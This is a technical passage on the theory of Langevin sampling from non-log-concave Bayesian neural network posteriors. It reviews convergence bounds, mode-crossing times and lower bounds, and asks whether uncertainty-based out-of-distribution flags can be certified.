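
Taming prevents divergence by limiting the size of each step. In a simple form, it replaces the gradient g with

g / (1 + √h‖g‖),

so the gradient part of a step never moves the weights by more than √h. For U = x⁴/4 and h = 0.01, an ordinary noiseless step from 15 lands at −18.75, and a tamed one lands at 14.90. The cost is extra bias where the ordinary step was already safe. At x = 1 the tamed gradient is 9% too small, although this error vanishes as h goes to zero.

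*The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (Lytras, Makras and Sabanis, 2026) extends taming to non-convex potentials with kinks and fast-growing gradients. It proves that on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to reach a W2 error of ε. The result requires that the gradient grows at most polynomially, that the curvature never falls below some fixed negative number, and that U is strongly convex between distant points.

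They list ReLU activations among the irregularities that these conditions allow. The ReLU function itself satisfies the conditions because it is convex, but the loss ½(1 − max(0, w))² does not, because its slope jumps downwards at w = 0. They check the conditions for a language model that uses squared ReLU units, whose slope is continuous.

That model, nanochat, has an architecture similar to GPT-2's. For a 12-layer version, Lytras and colleagues derive a lower bound on the curvature that falls like −‖θ‖¹⁴⁶. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual curvature may be much milder. But a Gaussian prior adds only a constant λ to the curvature, which cannot offset the bound at large weights, so they add a term proportional to ‖θ‖¹⁴⁹ to the potential. This term rises so steeply that if it equals 1 at some distance from the origin, it is about 1.5 million at a distance 10% greater and less than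 a millionth at a distance 10% smaller. The theorem covers this altered target, not the posterior with ordinary weight decay. In their training experiment, they set the injected noise to zero, so their good results are for an optimizer and are not evidence about sampling.

In *When Langevin Monte Carlo Meets Randomization*, Wang and Yang (2025) evaluate the gradient at a random moment within each step. One of their schemes adds a random share of the step's noise, computes the gradient at the resulting point, then adds the rest of the noise. For smooth targets, the error is proportional to h√d even without log-concavity. Randomizing does not by itself prevent divergence when the gradient has no global Lipschitz constant, as with the double-well potential x⁴/4 − x²/2. For such potentials, they modify the steps further and prove separate bounds.

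Neither approach makes a chain move between modes faster. Wang and Yang assume a log-Sobolev inequality, and the influence of the chain's starting point decays at a rate that depends on the inequality's constant. In the bound by Lytras and colleagues, the constants generally grow exponentially with the inverse temperature β, which they attribute to the difficulty of mixing between modes.

### What a Gaussian prior repairs

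Without a Gaussian prior, or equivalently weight decay, the posterior may not exist. Lytras and colleagues point out that nanochat's loss stays below a fixed limit however large the weights become. Without a prior, exp(−βu), where u is that loss, therefore has an infinite integral, so it doesn't define a probability distribution. A Gaussian prior makes the integral finite.

The prior also removes the freedom to rescale units. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) studies this symmetry alongside permutation. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 preserves the function, so without a prior, equally good weight settings extend to infinity. Kobialka and colleagues show that the Gaussian penalty is smallest at one scale, where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms.

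Far from the origin, the prior pulls the weights back. In a ReLU network with m layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by s > 0 multiplies the output by sᵐ. For the squared loss with a noise variance of 1, it follows that

θ·∇U(θ) ≥ λ‖θ‖² − (m/4) Σyᵢ².

At large distances the right-hand side is positive, so the gradient step points inwards. Wang and Yang's theorems require an inward pull of this kind. ULA can still diverge, because an inward step can overshoot.

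The copies, arcs and kinks all remain under the prior, because its density is the same for reordered, sign-flipped and split units, and adding a smooth term does not remove a kink. A stronger prior does not make the posterior log-concave either. In the y = ab model, the curvature at a = b = t in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other is λ + c − Nt², which is negative for any λ once t is large enough. Raising λ above c makes the curvature at the origin positive, but the only mode is then a = b = 0, where the network predicts zero for every input.

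## Sampling guarantees without log-concavity

The coupling proof for ULA used strong log-concavity to show that two chains with the same noise draw closer together. On a potential with several minima they can move apart. In *Non-asymptotic bounds for sampling algorithms without log-concavity*, Majka, Mijatović and Szpruch (2018) illustrate this with a double well, which has two minima separated by a hill. For a single weight x, take

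U(x) = Δ(x² − 1)²,

with minima at 1 and −1 and a hill of height Δ at zero. Two chains at 0.1 and −0.1 with the same noise tend to roll down opposite sides of the hill, and the gap between them at first grows exponentially at a rate of almost 4Δ. A guarantee for such a target needs a different assumption, and the usual choice is an inequality about the target as a whole.

### Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities

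A target π satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant λ* if, for every smooth function f of the weights,

Var(f) ≤ (1/λ*) · E‖∇f‖²,

where the variance and the average are over π. The largest such λ* is the spectral gap. (The asterisk distinguishes it from the prior precision λ.) The inequality means that a function can't vary much over the target without having a slope somewhere probable. In a double well, let f be −1 in the left well and 1 in the right one, and let it change only near the top of the hill. Its variance is about 1, but its slope is zero except where the target has very little probability, so λ* must be small.

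The log-Sobolev inequality is stronger. It uses the relative Fisher information of a distribution μ, which is the mean squared slope of the log-ratio between the two densities:

FI(μ‖π) = E‖∇ log(μ/π)‖², averaged over μ.

The target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ if, for every μ,

KL(μ‖π) ≤ FI(μ‖π)/(2ρ).

For a Gaussian target with variance 1/α and a copy of it shifted by m, the KL divergence is αm²/2 and the Fisher information is α²m², so the two sides of the inequality are equal when ρ = α. Every α-strongly log-concave target satisfies the inequality with ρ = α. The inequality also implies a Poincaré inequality with the same constant, so ρ can't exceed λ*.

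Along the Langevin diffusion, the KL divergence from the target falls at a rate equal to the Fisher information. Under a log-Sobolev inequality that rate is at least 2ρ times the divergence itself, which therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2ρt). Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, carried this argument over to finite steps. They show that one ULA step multiplies the KL divergence by at most e^(−ρh) and adds at most 6h²dL². If the curvature of U lies between −L and L everywhere and h ≤ ρ/(4L²), adding up the steps gives

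KL(μₖ‖π) ≤ e^(−ρhk) KL(μ₀‖π) + 8hdL²/ρ.

The bound does not require convexity. Reaching a KL divergence of δ takes about 16(L/ρ)²d/δ steps, times a logarithmic factor. The log-Sobolev inequality also implies that ρ·W2²/2 is at most the KL divergence, so the result limits the error in W2. With 1,000 weights, L/ρ = 100 and a permitted error of 0.1 in √ρ·W2, the formula gives 32 billion steps before the logarithmic factor is included. Pedrotti and Whalley's bound, which assumes strong log-concavity, gave 380,000 steps for the same numbers.

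*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound in Rényi divergence, a stricter measure that controls KL, W2 and total variation. It also covers targets that satisfy only a Poincaré inequality. For these targets, with a smooth potential and a reasonable starting distribution, the number of steps grows like d³ instead of d, partly because the diffusion converges slowly at first and only later at an exponential rate.

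Many targets that are not log-concave satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. Vempala and Wibisono give the example of a Gaussian density with a few small Gaussian bumps subtracted. Wang and Yang note that the inequality is a weaker condition than strong convexity outside a ball.

The inequality still holds after a bounded change to U, but its constant ρ can become much smaller. If the change varies by at most B between its lowest and highest values, the standard Holley–Stroock result guarantees only that ρ shrinks by no more than a factor of e^B. If a network's potential differs from a strongly convex function by an amount that varies by up to 0.01 per training example, then B can reach 500 with 50,000 examples, and the guaranteed ρ is smaller by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. The number of ULA steps in the bound grows like 1/ρ², so it is polynomial in the dimension and the amount of data only if 1/ρ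 is.

### How long a chain takes to cross

For the double well, the Eyring–Kramers formula from the theory of chemical reaction rates gives the mean time that the diffusion needs to get from one minimum to the other. The curvature is 8Δ at each minimum and −4Δ at the top of the hill, so for large Δ the time is about

2πe^Δ / √(8Δ · 4Δ) ≈ 1.1·e^Δ/Δ.

The spectral gap is about 2 divided by this time. The last column of the table assumes a step size of one tenth of 1/(8Δ), which is small enough for a chain to sample accurately within either well.

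| Barrier Δ | Mean crossing time | Spectral gap | ULA steps per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 0.0008 | 2 million |
| 20 | 27 million | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 43 billion |
| 40 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

(The gradient of this potential grows too fast for ULA's theorems. Majka and colleagues cap its growth far from the origin, which hardly affects the crossing time.)

Within a well, the chain's dependence on its starting point decays at a rate of 8Δ, or over roughly ten of these steps. A chain on the Δ = 20 target will therefore look settled after a few hundred steps, but even after a billion steps the chance that it has crossed is about 2%.

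Now suppose the networks in both wells agree on all the training data, but on some new input those in the right well give class A a probability of 0.95 and those in the left well give it 0.05. The mutual information is 0.71 bits under the exact posterior, but zero for a chain that stays in one well.

The barrier also grows with the dataset, because the potential sums the losses on all the examples. If the average loss per example is only 0.0004 higher for networks at the top of the hill than for those in the wells, the barrier is 20 with 50,000 examples and 40 with 100,000.

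The two-weight network from the previous section, with output b(ax + z), has this problem with very little data. With 100 labels that average 1 and a prior precision of 10, the barrier between its two modes is 40.5. The two-dimensional version of the crossing formula gives a mean crossing time of 4.5 × 10¹⁶. At a step size of 0.00056, that is about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 2.6 million years at a million steps per second. With 200 such labels, the barrier is 90 and the crossing takes about 3 × 10²¹ times as long. A single chain would miss the disagreement between the modes in any practical run.

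### A finite-time bound for SGLD

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound for the minibatch algorithm that practitioners use. They assume that each example's loss f is smooth and dissipative, which means that

θ·∇f(θ) ≥ m‖θ‖² − r

for some constants m > 0 and r ≥ 0. Far from the origin, the gradient step then pulls the weights inwards. Within a distance of √(r/m), the loss may have any number of minima. Weight decay makes a loss dissipative if the rest of its gradient is bounded. Smoothness is harder to satisfy, since networks with several layers generally violate it.

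Their inverse temperature β multiplies the average loss rather than the sum, so β = N gives the ordinary posterior. Write η for the step size on the average loss, as in the section on minibatches, and b for the minibatch size. Then

W2(μₖ, π) ≤ (C₀b^(−1/4) + C₁η^(1/4))·kη + C₂e^(−kη/T),

where the constants depend on d, β and the loss, and the time T grows in proportion to 1/λ* when λ* is small. The last term is the influence of the starting point and shrinks as the run gets longer. The other terms grow with the length of the run, unlike the bias in the ULA bounds. Raginsky and colleagues therefore choose a run just long enough for the starting point to fade and then make η small enough to control the rest. Up to logarithms and a polynomial in β and d, the number of steps is

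1/(λ*ε⁴).

The part of the W2 error that the step size controls is ε times a factor of order β(β + d)²/λ*. Keeping that part fixed as λ* shrinks requires ε to shrink in proportion to λ*, so the number of steps grows like 1/λ*⁵.

Minibatches also add an error proportional to b^(−1/4)·log(1/ε), which a smaller step size does not remove. With minibatches of b = 500 examples and ε = 0.1, this expression is 0.49, almost five times ε. Raginsky and colleagues suggest using at least (log(1/ε)/ε)⁴ examples per minibatch to offset the error. For ε = 0.1 that is about 281,000, more than five times the size of a 50,000-image training set, so one might as well use full gradients.

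The residual probably comes more from the method of proof than from the algorithm. Majka and colleagues show that for averages of smooth functions of the weights, the difference between the minibatch chain and the exact diffusion is proportional to the step size, regardless of the variance of the gradient noise. A predicted probability is a smooth function of the weights if the activations are smooth. But their theorem requires a dissipative potential whose gradient has bounded derivatives, and most networks don't meet that condition.

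The spectral gap λ* is a more serious obstacle. Raginsky and colleagues prove that it is positive, but their bound allows 1/λ* to be exponential in β + d. They call this estimate very conservative. If λ* were e^(−d) for the digit classifier with 79,510 weights, 1/λ* would have about 34,500 digits.

For the ordinary posterior, the estimate is even weaker. The prior supplies the weight decay, which is λ/N per example, so the constant m shrinks as the dataset size N grows. Substituting this into the explicit formula gives an exponent that grows like N³.

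They hope that exploiting the structure of particular problems can avoid the exponential dependence on d. For example, smoothing the loss by averaging over nearby weights gives a bound on 1/λ* that does not depend on d, although the chain then samples a different target. The exponential dependence on β, however, is unavoidable when there are several separate minima. Since β is N for the ordinary posterior, this agrees with the double well, where the barrier grows with the number of examples.

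*Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of full-gradient steps from order d/(λ*ε⁴) to d/(λ*ε), where the spectral gap λ* is slightly different but can also be exponentially small in d. The error ε is the excess in expected training loss, so a small ε is only weak evidence that an uncertainty score is accurate. In the double well, a chain that never leaves one well has the same expected loss as the exact posterior but never samples half of the networks.

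### Fisher information and the weights of the modes

When finding a global minimum is too hard, optimization theorems often guarantee only a point where the gradient is small. *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for sampling. If U is smooth, the distribution of ULA's iterates, averaged over the run, reaches a Fisher information of at most ε after on the order of L²d²/ε² steps. The theorem doesn't assume convexity or a log-Sobolev inequality, and the bound has no exponential terms.

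A small Fisher information means the sampled density has nearly the right slope wherever the samples are. It does not ensure that each well has the right share of the probability. Suppose the samples have the right shape within each well but the wrong proportions between wells. The ratio μ/π is then constant in each well, so its logarithm has zero slope there. The slope is nonzero only on the hill between the wells, where there are almost no samples, so the Fisher information stays small.

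For the double well, if a fraction p of a chain's samples are in one well and q in the other, the Fisher information can be as low as 4(√p − √q)² divided by the mean crossing time. The next table compares a chain stuck in one well with samples that are split between the wells in the right proportions but all shifted by a tenth of a well's standard deviation.

| Error in the samples | Total variation distance | Fisher information, Δ = 10 | Fisher information, Δ = 20 |
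|---|---|---|---|
| All in one well | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.00000015 |
| Shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

By this measure, the stuck chain is about 500 times better than the shifted samples at Δ = 10 and about ten million times better at Δ = 20. But the shift would barely change the uncertainty score, while the stuck chain gives a mutual information of zero instead of 0.71 bits. A log-Sobolev inequality bounds the KL divergence by the Fisher information divided by 2ρ, so the bound again depends on the crossing time.

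Running many chains from random starting points doesn't correct the proportion of samples in each well, because each chain ends up in whichever well its starting point leads to. If one well holds 1% of the posterior but half of the chains start there, the networks will seem to disagree much more than they should. If it holds half of the posterior but only 1% of the chains start there, they will seem to disagree too little. The Fisher information may be tiny in both cases.

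Chewi, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher information lower bounds for sampling*, give lower bounds on the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach even this weaker goal. Averaged ULA is optimal when the permitted Fisher information is large. When it is small, the number of evaluations any algorithm needs must grow polynomially in the inverse of the error, whereas rejection steps make logarithmic growth possible for log-concave targets.

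### Lower bounds for every algorithm

A better algorithm might cross between modes faster than Langevin steps do. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, prove that no algorithm can do so for every smooth target. They allow any method that can evaluate U and its gradient at points of its choice. For targets with smoothness constant L and a mean squared distance from the origin of at most M, the number of evaluations needed for a total variation error of ε is, in the worst case,

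(LM/(dε))^Θ(d).

The exponent Θ(d) is proportional to d, and He and Zhang construct an algorithm that attains this order. For a Gaussian centred on the origin, LM/d is the average variance over all directions divided by the smallest variance. With only 100 weights, LM/d = 100 and ε = 0.01, He and Zhang's explicit lower bound is about 10⁷⁸ evaluations.

In their proof, He and Zhang start from a Gaussian and flatten its density into a plateau on a ring far from the centre. They then lower the potential inside one small ball somewhere on the plateau, so that the ball holds about 9ε of the probability. The potential and its gradient outside the ball don't depend on where the ball is, so evaluating them at a point there shows only that the ball doesn't contain that point. An algorithm that doesn't find the ball can't sample to within ε.

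The number of possible hiding places depends on the radius of the ring and the radius of the ball. The ring can have a radius of about √(M/ε), because moving a fraction ε of the probability out to that distance adds about M to the mean squared distance. The ball needs a radius of about √(d/L), up to a logarithmic factor, because the potential has to drop far enough inside it without curving by more than L. The number of disjoint balls that fit on the ring grows roughly like the ratio of the ring's radius to the ball's, raised to the power d, and the algorithm has to search a substantial fraction of them. Without the plateau, a plain Gaussian would have so little density at the ring that the potential would have to drop much further, which would require larger balls.

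With ε = 0.01, the ball contains about 9% of the probability. If the networks inside it confidently predict one class for some input and all the others confidently predict another, an algorithm that misses the ball estimates the mutual information as zero instead of 0.44 bits.

Trained networks may not resemble these targets. Gradient descent regularly finds good networks, but it would be unlikely to find the hidden ball, because the plateau doesn't slope towards it. He and Zhang point to easier cases. A polynomial number of evaluations is enough for some mixtures of Gaussians. They also cite a bound for targets that are strongly log-concave outside a ball of radius R. The bound grows only linearly with d but contains the factor e^(32LR²). This helps when LR² is small, but L usually grows with the number of examples.

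Another of their examples is a mixture of 2^d Gaussians whose centres depend on a matrix J. If the eigenvalues of J all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the mixture is strongly log-concave despite its many components, and ordinary Langevin methods sample it efficiently. But if the eigenvalues can be anything up to 3, an efficient sampler for every such J would imply NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false.

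The reply is fair to the extent that a worst-case bound does not determine how fast sampling is for a particular network. But the network with two weights is an ordinary regression model, not designed to be hard, and even its crossing time grows exponentially with the number of labels. To certify the samples for a given network, we must prove that its log-Sobolev constant or spectral gap is not exponentially small, and such proofs exist only for certain kinds of network.

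## Networks whose posteriors can provably be sampled

Several kinds of network have proofs that sampling takes a reasonable time, but the proofs differ in what converges. If the distribution of the sampled weights or predictions approaches that of the posterior, the uncertainty score also becomes accurate, by the arguments for premise 2. The sampled networks may disagree far too much or too little on a new input if only the training loss converges.

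### Log-concave coupling

McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, study a network with one hidden layer of K units:

f(x) = Σ cₖ ψ(wₖ·x), summed over the units k.

Each unit has q input weights wₖ, and only these are random. The outer weights cₖ are fixed at V/K or −V/K for some constant V. The activation ψ is smooth, such as tanh, and all input coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The prior is uniform over the ℓ1 ball, so the absolute values of each unit's input weights add up to at most 1. On this set, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−(β/2) Σ rᵢ²), where rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the error on example i.

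In a direction that moves each wₖ by uₖ, the curvature of the potential is

β Σᵢ ( Σₖ cₖ ψ′(wₖ·xᵢ)(uₖ·xᵢ) )² − β Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢ cₖ ψ″(wₖ·xᵢ)(uₖ·xᵢ)².

The squared part is never negative. The other part can have either sign, and it is why the posterior can have several modes. McDonald and Barron offset it with auxiliary random numbers:

1. For each example i and unit k, draw ξᵢₖ from a Gaussian with mean wₖ·xᵢ and variance 1/ρ.
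2. Hold ξ fixed and look at the weights. Their density is now the posterior multiplied by Gaussian factors, which add ρ(uₖ·xᵢ)² to the curvature for every i and k. If ρ is at least as large as βrᵢcₖψ″ can ever be, the total curvature is never negative, so the weights given ξ are log-concave.
3. Average over the weights to get the density of ξ alone. It is log-concave if, given ξ, no unit-length combination of the numbers wₖ·xᵢ has a variance above 1/ρ.
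4. Sample ξ from its own density, then sample the weights given ξ. The weights are then a draw from the original posterior, although both densities were log-concave.

Sampling ξ requires the gradient of its log density, which is ρ times the difference between the average of wₖ·xᵢ given ξ and ξᵢₖ itself. An inner chain over the weights can estimate that average. (To complete the proof, McDonald and Barron also confine ξ to a set of very probable values and make ρ slightly larger.)

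The noise variance must be small enough for step 2 and large enough for step 3. Suppose that the posterior of a single weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation s, centred at m and −m. Without the auxiliary number, this mixture is log-concave only if m ≤ s. With it, step 2 requires the noise variance to be at most s⁴/(m² − s²), and step 3 requires it to be at least m² − s². Both conditions can hold only if m is at most about 1.41s. At that limit, the density between the two peaks dips by only 28%. In this example, the coupling can therefore merge overlapping modes but not well-separated ones. The modes of the earlier two-weight network are about 36 standard deviations apart.

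For the full network, step 3 is the hard part. McDonald and Barron prove it when

Kq ≥ A(βN)² and K·log(2Kq/δ) ≤ βN,

where A depends on the range of the labels, V and the activation, and δ is a small number such as 1/300. The number of weights Kq must therefore exceed the square of the number of examples times the inverse temperature. With N = 10,000, β = 1 and A = 1, the network needs 100 million weights but can have at most about 400 units, so each input must have at least 250,000 coordinates. They suggest β = N^(−1/4) and K = N^(1/4), which gives β = 0.1, 10 units and 100,000 coordinates. Repeating the same coordinates many times also satisfies the condition. The network can then compute the same functions as before, but the prior is more concentrated.

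That concentration limits what the network can learn. With 100,000 coordinates, wₖ·x has a standard deviation of at most 0.0045 under the prior. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is at most about βN/2 = 500, spread over a million weights. For tanh units with V = 1, the posterior average of |f(x)| is therefore at most about 0.05 at any allowed input, even if every label is 1 or −1. A larger A lowers this limit. The theorem thus provides samples from the right distribution, but in this regime the sampled networks have hardly learned anything, so a flag built on them would be of little use.

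McDonald and Barron conjecture that Kq only has to grow like βN, which would remove this limit. They also prove bounds on the prediction error, but for a different prior that restricts the weights to a grid, and they leave the connection between the two results for future work. The choice of sampler, its step size and the condition number also remain open. *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024), a related paper, adds one unit at a time and includes a Gaussian prior. Its main condition keeps the prior variance so small that the posterior is log-concave even without the coupling, though the coupling also works for slightly wider priors.

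### Any width, with enough regularization

A proof by Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets*, places no condition on the width or the number of examples. Their network also has one hidden layer and fixed outer weights a, with a smooth, bounded activation. The chain is ULA on the average loss plus a penalty (r/2)‖W‖² on the trained weights W. They require

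r > 2s²B²‖a‖² for squared loss, or r > s²B²‖a‖²/2 for logistic loss,

where s is the steepest slope of the activation and B the length of the longest input. Above this threshold, the squared gradient far from the origin outgrows the sum of the curvatures. The target then satisfies a Poincaré inequality, and ULA's distribution, averaged over the run, converges to the target in total variation.

This result shows that the distribution of the weights converges, so it could be applied to an out-of-distribution flag. But the bound on the number of steps grows as C²/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted total variation distance and C is the Poincaré constant (the reciprocal of the spectral gap). Kumar and colleagues do not bound C. They call bounding it a very challenging question and note that generic bounds are exponential in the dimension.

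For a common choice of outer weights, the constant is harmless because the penalty makes the target log-concave. With logistic loss, tanh units, inputs of length at most 1, and outer weights of ±1/√K, the threshold is r = 0.5. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in size and the slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 in size, so the curvature of the average loss is at least −0.77/√K. For K ≥ 3 units, this bound is above −0.5, and the penalty more than offsets the negative curvature. The posterior then has a single mode, and the theorems for strongly log-concave targets apply.

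A penalty this strong leaves little for a flag to detect. At the threshold, setting the gradient to zero shows that the most probable network never gives either class a probability above 70%, however clear the training data are. The penalty applies to the average loss, so in the ordinary posterior it corresponds to a prior precision of Nr, or 25,000 for 50,000 examples. For an input of length 1 in a direction that never occurred in training, every sampled network gives each class a probability very close to one half, and the mutual information is about 0.000007 bits. Predictive entropy would be near its maximum, but so would the entropy of a single trained network's prediction.

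Kumar and colleagues mention another way to prove an isoperimetric inequality. The potential is the sum of a strongly convex penalty and a function with bounded slope, which implies a log-Sobolev inequality. This argument also works for weaker penalties, but the log-Sobolev constant can then be exponentially small.

### Starting close to the true parameters

A posterior can be log-concave where nearly all of its probability lies without being log-concave everywhere. Nickl and Wang (2022), in *On Polynomial-Time Computation of High-Dimensional Posterior Measures by Langevin-Type Algorithms*, use this for nonlinear regression with a Gaussian prior. They assume that some true parameter θ₀ generated the data and that any small change to θ₀ changes the model's output by a comparable amount. They show that, with high probability over the data, the potential then curves upwards in a region around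 θ₀ and the posterior concentrates there. They also need the sampler to start inside this region.

Nickl and Wang keep the posterior's potential unchanged near the starting point and replace it further out with a convex function, so that the resulting surrogate is log-concave everywhere. ULA samples this surrogate instead of the posterior, and a separate proof shows that the two are close in W2. *On gradient stability in nonlinear PDE models* (2026) follows the same two steps for other models from physics. The total error therefore has two parts, the sampler's error on the surrogate and the surrogate's distance from the posterior, and a longer run reduces only the first.

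The required computation grows polynomially with the number of observations, the number of parameters and 1/ε. Nickl and Wang work through the example of a Schrödinger equation with an unknown potential and find a starting point by convex optimization. In such a model, the estimates of the posterior mean and of posterior averages of other smooth functions of the parameters are provably accurate, and so is any uncertainty score that depends smoothly on those averages.

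Networks generally violate the assumption about θ₀. In the network with output abx, raising a and lowering b by the same small amount at a = b leaves the output unchanged to first order. So at a perfect fit, the data add no curvature in that direction, however many examples there are. With the earlier 100 labels that average 1 and a prior precision of 10, the potential stops being convex only 1.9 standard deviations from the mode. A convex region around the mode therefore excludes a noticeable share of the probability, even for that mode alone.

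A surrogate built around one mode also leaves out every other mode. For this network, which has two modes, such a surrogate is at a W2 distance of about 1.9 from the posterior, because half of the probability has to move 2.7 units. With the extra input z, the network's modes make different predictions, and a chain confined to one mode gives the standard deviation of 0.2 found earlier instead of 0.97. Starting close to a good solution speeds up sampling but excludes the disagreement between modes that the flag should detect.

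### Very wide networks

*Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) proves that, after a suitable change of variables, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the hidden layers get wider. The proof covers networks of any depth, including those with convolutional and attention layers, provided they have a linear output layer, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the labels.

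Once the hidden weights are fixed, the output layer is a Bayesian linear regression. Let Ψ be the matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs on the training inputs, scaled by the width. The posterior of the output weights is then exactly Gaussian, with covariance and mean

Σ = (I + ΨᵀΨ/σ²)⁻¹ and μ = ΣΨᵀy/σ².

Hron and colleagues replace the output weights w with φ = Σ^(−1/2)(w − μ) and keep the hidden weights unchanged. For any hidden weights, φ is a standard Gaussian. The data still affect the posterior over the hidden weights, but only through ΨΨᵀ, a matrix of similarities between the last hidden layer's outputs for each pair of training inputs. In a very wide network, this matrix is almost the same for nearly all hidden weights drawn from the prior. The data are then almost equally likely under nearly all of these hidden weights, so the posterior over the hidden weights tends to the prior.

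The KL divergence between a standard Gaussian and the transformed posterior therefore tends to zero as the width grows. One can draw standard Gaussian samples and reverse the transformation to get nearly correct posterior samples without running a chain. Hron and colleagues also prove that the distribution of the functions the networks compute converges. The total variation distance also tends to zero, so any bounded uncertainty score converges at every input.

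This result could apply directly to out-of-distribution flags, at least for regression. However, the theorem describes a limit and gives no error bound for a network of a given width. It also requires Gaussian noise, which excludes ordinary classifiers. Because the hidden weights keep their prior distribution, a network in this limit learns only through its output layer. Its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on its architecture and prior.

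At finite width the transformation is still exact, and it can speed up a chain. For linear models with N observations, Hron and colleagues calculate that Langevin steps can be √N/σ times larger, which is a factor of 1,000 for N = 10,000 and σ = 0.1. They prove that in wide networks the gradient is close to that of a Gaussian except in a region with little posterior probability. They warn that a chain could still linger in that region, though this did not happen in their experiments. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples a chain is equivalent to, rose by up to 50 times. With a 20-layer residual network, it rose tenfold only when the top layer had at least about as many units as there were observations.

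*Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) builds on this transformation. Ordinary Langevin proposals with an accept-or-reject test need careful retuning as the dimension grows, or the chain rejects nearly all of them. The paper therefore uses proposals designed for infinitely many dimensions.

### Lazy training

Wide networks also allow proofs about the training loss. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, multiply the network's output by a large constant so tiny changes in the weights can fit the data. This is called lazy training because the weights stay close to their random starting values.

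Oberweis and Cayci's proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per training example. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights on two examples. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive, some change in the weights can always reduce the error, so training does not get stuck. For a wide enough network, this eigenvalue is positive at initialization and changes little while the weights stay near their initial values. They prove that the expected gap between the loss and its minimum then shrinks exponentially.

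Despite the title, they study a continuous-time model of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, not the SGLD that Welling and Teh proposed for sampling. All the noise in this model comes from the choice of training examples. That noise vanishes at a minimum that fits every example, so each run settles on a single network. Repeated runs would give different networks, but their disagreement on a new input would depend on the random starting weights, and the theorem does not relate that disagreement to the posterior.

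### Low loss without the right disagreement

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves a loss bound for deep networks of finite width whose weights need not stay near their starting values. The bound applies to the exact Langevin diffusion with full gradients, squared loss and smooth, bounded activations, started from a random draw from the prior. As before, β multiplies the average loss, so β = N gives the ordinary posterior with a noise variance of 1.

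Other loss bounds usually rely on the diffusion converging to its stationary distribution, at a speed set by a log-Sobolev constant or spectral gap. Tsipory and colleagues avoid this step by using a version of the second law of thermodynamics, under which the distribution of the networks can't move further from the stationary distribution over time. The stationary distribution is the prior reweighted by exp(−β × loss), so the distribution of the networks can't get too far from the prior either. If an event has probability P at the start, its probability at every later time is at most about P^(c/β) for some constant c.

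They apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is too low. At the start, the probability of this event is exponentially small in K/N, up to logarithms, where K is the width. Raising that probability to the power c/β gives a bound exponentially small in K/(βN), so the width has to exceed βN. With that width, the expected loss falls exponentially, at a rate independent of β, until it reaches a floor set by the noise.

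Ignoring constants and logarithms, the floor is N/β for a standard network with one hidden layer and N²/β for a deeper one. To guarantee a loss of 0.01 with 1,000 examples, a network with one hidden layer needs β = 100,000 and a width of 100 million, while a deeper network needs β = 100 million and a width of 100 billion. For the ordinary posterior with a noise variance of 1, the floor is at least of order 1, which is no better than the loss from always predicting zero when the labels are 1 and −1.

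Even a tight loss bound would not certify a flag. For example, if a linear model θ₁x + θ₂z is trained only on inputs with z = 0, its loss depends only on θ₁. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, β = 100,000 and x² averaging 1, the loss settles within about 10 units of time, but θ₂ stays correlated with its starting value for about 100,000 units. The table shows three sets of runs after 10 units, all with the same starting distribution of θ₁. The last column is for the unfamiliar input x = 0, z = 1.

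| Starting values of θ₂ | Expected training loss | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Same in all three | 0.014 |
| Drawn from the prior | Same in all three | 1 |
| Ten times as spread out as the prior | Same in all three | 10 |

Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation is 1. Starting the chain from the prior, as Tsipory and colleagues do, gives the right answer here because the data don't affect θ₂. When the data partly determine a weight, the prior is no longer the correct distribution for it, and a low loss doesn't show that the chain has corrected the error.

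The inequality for rare events does not help either, because it is useful only for events that are exponentially rare at the start. One could apply it to pairs of independent runs to bound how often two networks agree on an unfamiliar input. But even if only 1% of pairs agreed at the start, the bound for later times would be about 0.01^(c/β), which is practically 1 when β is 100,000.

The following table compares the results.

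| Result | Networks covered | Main conditions | What converges | Use for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Barron | One hidden layer, fixed outer weights | Kq ≥ A(βN)², uniform prior on the ℓ1 ball | Weights, given a suitable log-concave sampler | Valid in principle, but the networks learn very little |
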